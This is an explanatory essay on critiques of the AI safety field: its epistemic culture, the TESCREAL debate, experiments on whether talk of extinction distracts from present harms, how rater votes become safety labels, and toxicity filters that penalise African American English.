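In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the people in AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. A typical recruit might join a student group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company and keep using the same forums to decide what to work on. The community also had financial help from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose Future Fund paid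 for many of its projects in 2022. The fund collapsed with his exchange later that year, but the community kept growing.

This account explains how someone could work in AI safety for years without meeting a specialist in lending discrimination, but it may not explain the topics of the conference papers. The share of safety papers about attacking or constraining models rose from 18% to 60% between 2020 and 2025, as chatbots spread. Companies selling chatbots would have wanted much of that research even if nobody had worried about extinction.

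In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) judge the field more generously, concluding that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering and that people should stop treating existential risk as its defining subject. They searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed references from eleven influential papers, and collected 383 papers, which they sorted by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on blurred images or badly labelled data. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

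Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms influenced this result. They looked for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". A search for "robust" will find many papers about noise, and the range of topics they found is mostly technical. They did not search for "fair" or "bias", so the review can't show how much attention researchers pay to discrimination.

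Silva and Oduro call the field narrow and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call it broad, but both found that few peer-reviewed papers are mainly about catastrophe. Both also left out most of the venues where people who fear catastrophe like to publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that their review excludes the online forums central to parts of the community.

### The argument about eugenics

Silva and Oduro say it is no accident that AI safety leaves out racism, drawing on a historical argument by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward to technology that transforms or surpasses human beings. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists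 try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains the connection to eugenics. The first eugenicists wanted to change the human population by controlling who had children. Some also imagined a superior species that would replace humanity, an idea that became transhumanism. From the 1970s, genetic engineering and then other new technologies offered a way to create such a species without selective breeding. Torres, a former longtermist, says the old prejudices about race and disability are still common in these movements.

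*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises the conclusion that the people building artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that could do nearly any mental task) have inherited the values of eugenics. According to the page, their systems harm marginalised groups, and these developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability for that harm.

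Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will decide much of the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Republicans and Democrats similarly agree on holding elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman. According to Brennan, the main disagreement is factual. People who expect AI to kill everyone within 30 years will make it a priority, and those who don't will worry more about something else, such as climate change.

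Other critics share some of Torres's politics. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compare the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory and want the left to have its own futurism. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) suggests separating the concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, just as people who all value justice can disagree about what it requires. The criticisms of TESCREAL would then apply to one conception of AI safety and leave room for better ones.

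The history of these movements is a reason to examine particular judgements, such as how a forecaster measures intelligence or whose losses an estimate leaves out. It does not settle whether the movements' claims are true, just as the carmakers' motives for blaming drivers did not settle whether drivers were at fault.

Gebru and Torres make a second argument that does not depend on the history. In the abstract of their paper, as reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they say that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific use, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Developers can reply that they test particular models for particular dangers, which doesn't require a definition of AGI. That seems right, but good results on those tests are little evidence of safety in the many untested uses of a system meant to do almost anything.

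In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Lazar and Nelson argued that a technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that researchers also had to study the institutions and people around a model. Governments and companies were turning to the field for answers at the time, while the people still setting its research priorities mostly had technical training. In November 2023, Lazar helped run a meeting at Stanford, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), that brought safety researchers together with people who work on fairness and accountability.

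### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The advice assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. They registered their hypotheses beforehand. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the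 style consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

After reading about extinction, people rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the third and largest experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

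One exception came from the second experiment, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. Overall, the evidence counts against the idea that a few frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias.

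The experiments are much weaker evidence about money. Someone rating several dangers can give them all high scores, but a budget has a fixed total. If a foundation with $10 million for AI research moves $4 million to work on extinction, its other projects lose $4 million, even if the director is as worried about bias as ever. The participants were also members of the public who saw the headlines once, whereas officials and grant-makers may hear the same message for years from people they trust. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, also concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

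There is less evidence about institutions. Lazar and Nelson observed in 2023 that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current products. This looks like distraction from current harms, but the companies might have cut those teams anyway. Similarly, Bankman-Fried's money might never have gone to research on discrimination. Settling the question would require finding out what funders and companies would otherwise have paid for, which is much harder than running a survey.

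Campaigners against AI catastrophe may need to talk about other harms to build public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement. They cite evidence that concern about AI rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### How votes become safety labels

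Developers also decide whose harm counts when they choose which of a chatbot's replies to treat as unsafe. They often pay raters to read conversations and judge whether each reply is acceptable, then combine the votes into one label, usually by majority or average. They use these labels to train filters that block bad replies, to train the chatbot itself, and to score it in tests.

Combining the votes hides who cast them. In the following invented example, 100 raters judge two replies.

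| Raters who call it unsafe | Group A (80 raters) | Group B (20 raters) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 16 (20%) | 4 (20%) | 20% |
| Second reply | 4 (5%) | 16 (80%) | 20% |

Both replies get the label "safe", with the same average. The first is mildly controversial with everyone. Most of group B thinks the second is unsafe, perhaps because it contains an insult that people outside the group don't recognise. If the developer hired equal numbers from each group, about 43% of the raters would call the second reply unsafe, and it would still pass a majority vote. The developer therefore has to keep each group's results separate as well as recruit a mixed group.

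Aroyo and colleagues built the *DICES Dataset* (2023), which contains 1,340 conversations with chatbots and more than 2.5 million individual ratings from large, varied pools of people. Raters judged each conversation in five categories, including harm, bias and misinformation. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) notes that the dataset balances the raters' backgrounds, records their gender, race and age group, and treats their differences as diversity, not error. Researchers can therefore see how opinion on a reply was divided rather than only a single verdict.

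Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that the number of conversations is small, that they don't yet know how many raters each one needs, and that it is unclear how a developer should turn a pattern of disagreement into a decision. They also say more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from noise, meaning votes that reflect a rater's mistake, a confusing question or a garbled conversation.

### Telling disagreement from noise

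Small groups of raters can differ widely by chance. If every rater in two groups of ten has a 30% chance of calling a certain reply unsafe, the groups' totals will still differ by at least three votes, or 30 percentage points, about 22% of the time. In a set of 1,340 such conversations, nearly 300 would seem to show a disagreement between the groups where none exists. With 100 raters in each group, a gap of at least 30 percentage points would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 conversations.

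Adding more raters does not remove every kind of noise. If a company recruits its younger raters through a website that pays by the task, more of them may rush and click "safe" each time. The result will look like a difference between generations, and a larger sample will only make it look more certain. Researchers can include a few replies that are obviously safe or dangerous and discard raters who get those wrong. They can also repeat a question later to check for consistent answers, though a rater who always clicks "safe" will pass that check.

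Another method is to analyze many conversations together. Aroyo and colleagues used multilevel models to estimate how much of the variation in votes is associated with the conversation, the individual rater and the rater's group. Such models can account for a single strict rater who would otherwise make a small group seem strict. If a group's members consistently object to the same kind of reply, and careless raters are not the cause, the difference is probably real.

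A real difference between raters doesn't show who is right. If three raters out of 100 know that a phrase is a local threat, the other 97 are wrong about it, and the developer should follow the three. If three raters object to all swearing, that is a preference most people don't share. Asking raters for their reasons would often show which case applies. The philosophers' intersubjective concept of safety, which rests on shared evidence, fits the first case well, because the three can explain the threat to everyone else.

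Blocking every reply that a majority of any one group calls unsafe would not work with small groups, because chance alone would block too many replies. If there were ten groups of ten raters, and each rater had a 30% chance of objecting, at least one group would reach a majority against nearly two replies in five. The chatbot would then refuse many harmless requests, including some from the people the rule was supposed to protect.

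### Filters that penalise a dialect

Filters can treat people unequally even when they block a lot of real abuse. Silva and Oduro cite papers published between 2020 and 2025 which found that three kinds of safety measure can harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. The measures are detoxification, which trains a model to avoid toxic language; software that detects toxic or hateful messages; and alignment training. The alignment paper dates from 2025, so the problem is not limited to older, cruder filters.

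These papers are the best support for the third expectation, because a safety measure caused the harm and the researchers still described it in the language of ethics. The pattern continues in recent work on language models and other generative AI. By Silva and Oduro's approximate count, race-focused papers on such systems rose from one in 2020 to 37 in 2025, and 76 of the 79 published over the whole period framed the harm as a matter of ethics. The safety class contained 91 papers on tests for harm and trustworthiness, a topic that includes biased outputs, but none of them discussed race more than in passing.

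Such a bias can enter a filter through its labels. If most raters don't speak a dialect, they may mistake a joking insult between friends for a real one. A filter trained on their labels will learn to treat features of the dialect, including words unrelated to insults, as signs of abuse, even if nobody involved dislikes the people who speak it.

The usual test, which checks the filter against the raters' labels, may then miss the fault. Suppose raters mislabel 100 of 1,000 harmless messages in the dialect as toxic, and the filter blocks exactly those 100. The test will show no mistakes on these messages, even though the filter blocked one harmless message in ten. A more accurate filter that let those 100 through would score worse.

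Making the filter more lenient for everyone would let through more harmless messages, but also more real abuse, some of it aimed at the same speakers. Correcting the labels at least partly avoids this trade-off. A developer could ask people who speak the dialect to label a fresh sample, though they will sometimes disagree about whether a word is affectionate or cruel. The developer could then compare the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks in each variety of English. If the filter wrongly blocks 10% in the dialect and 2% in standard English, about 300 harmless messages in each variety would normally be enough to reveal the gap.
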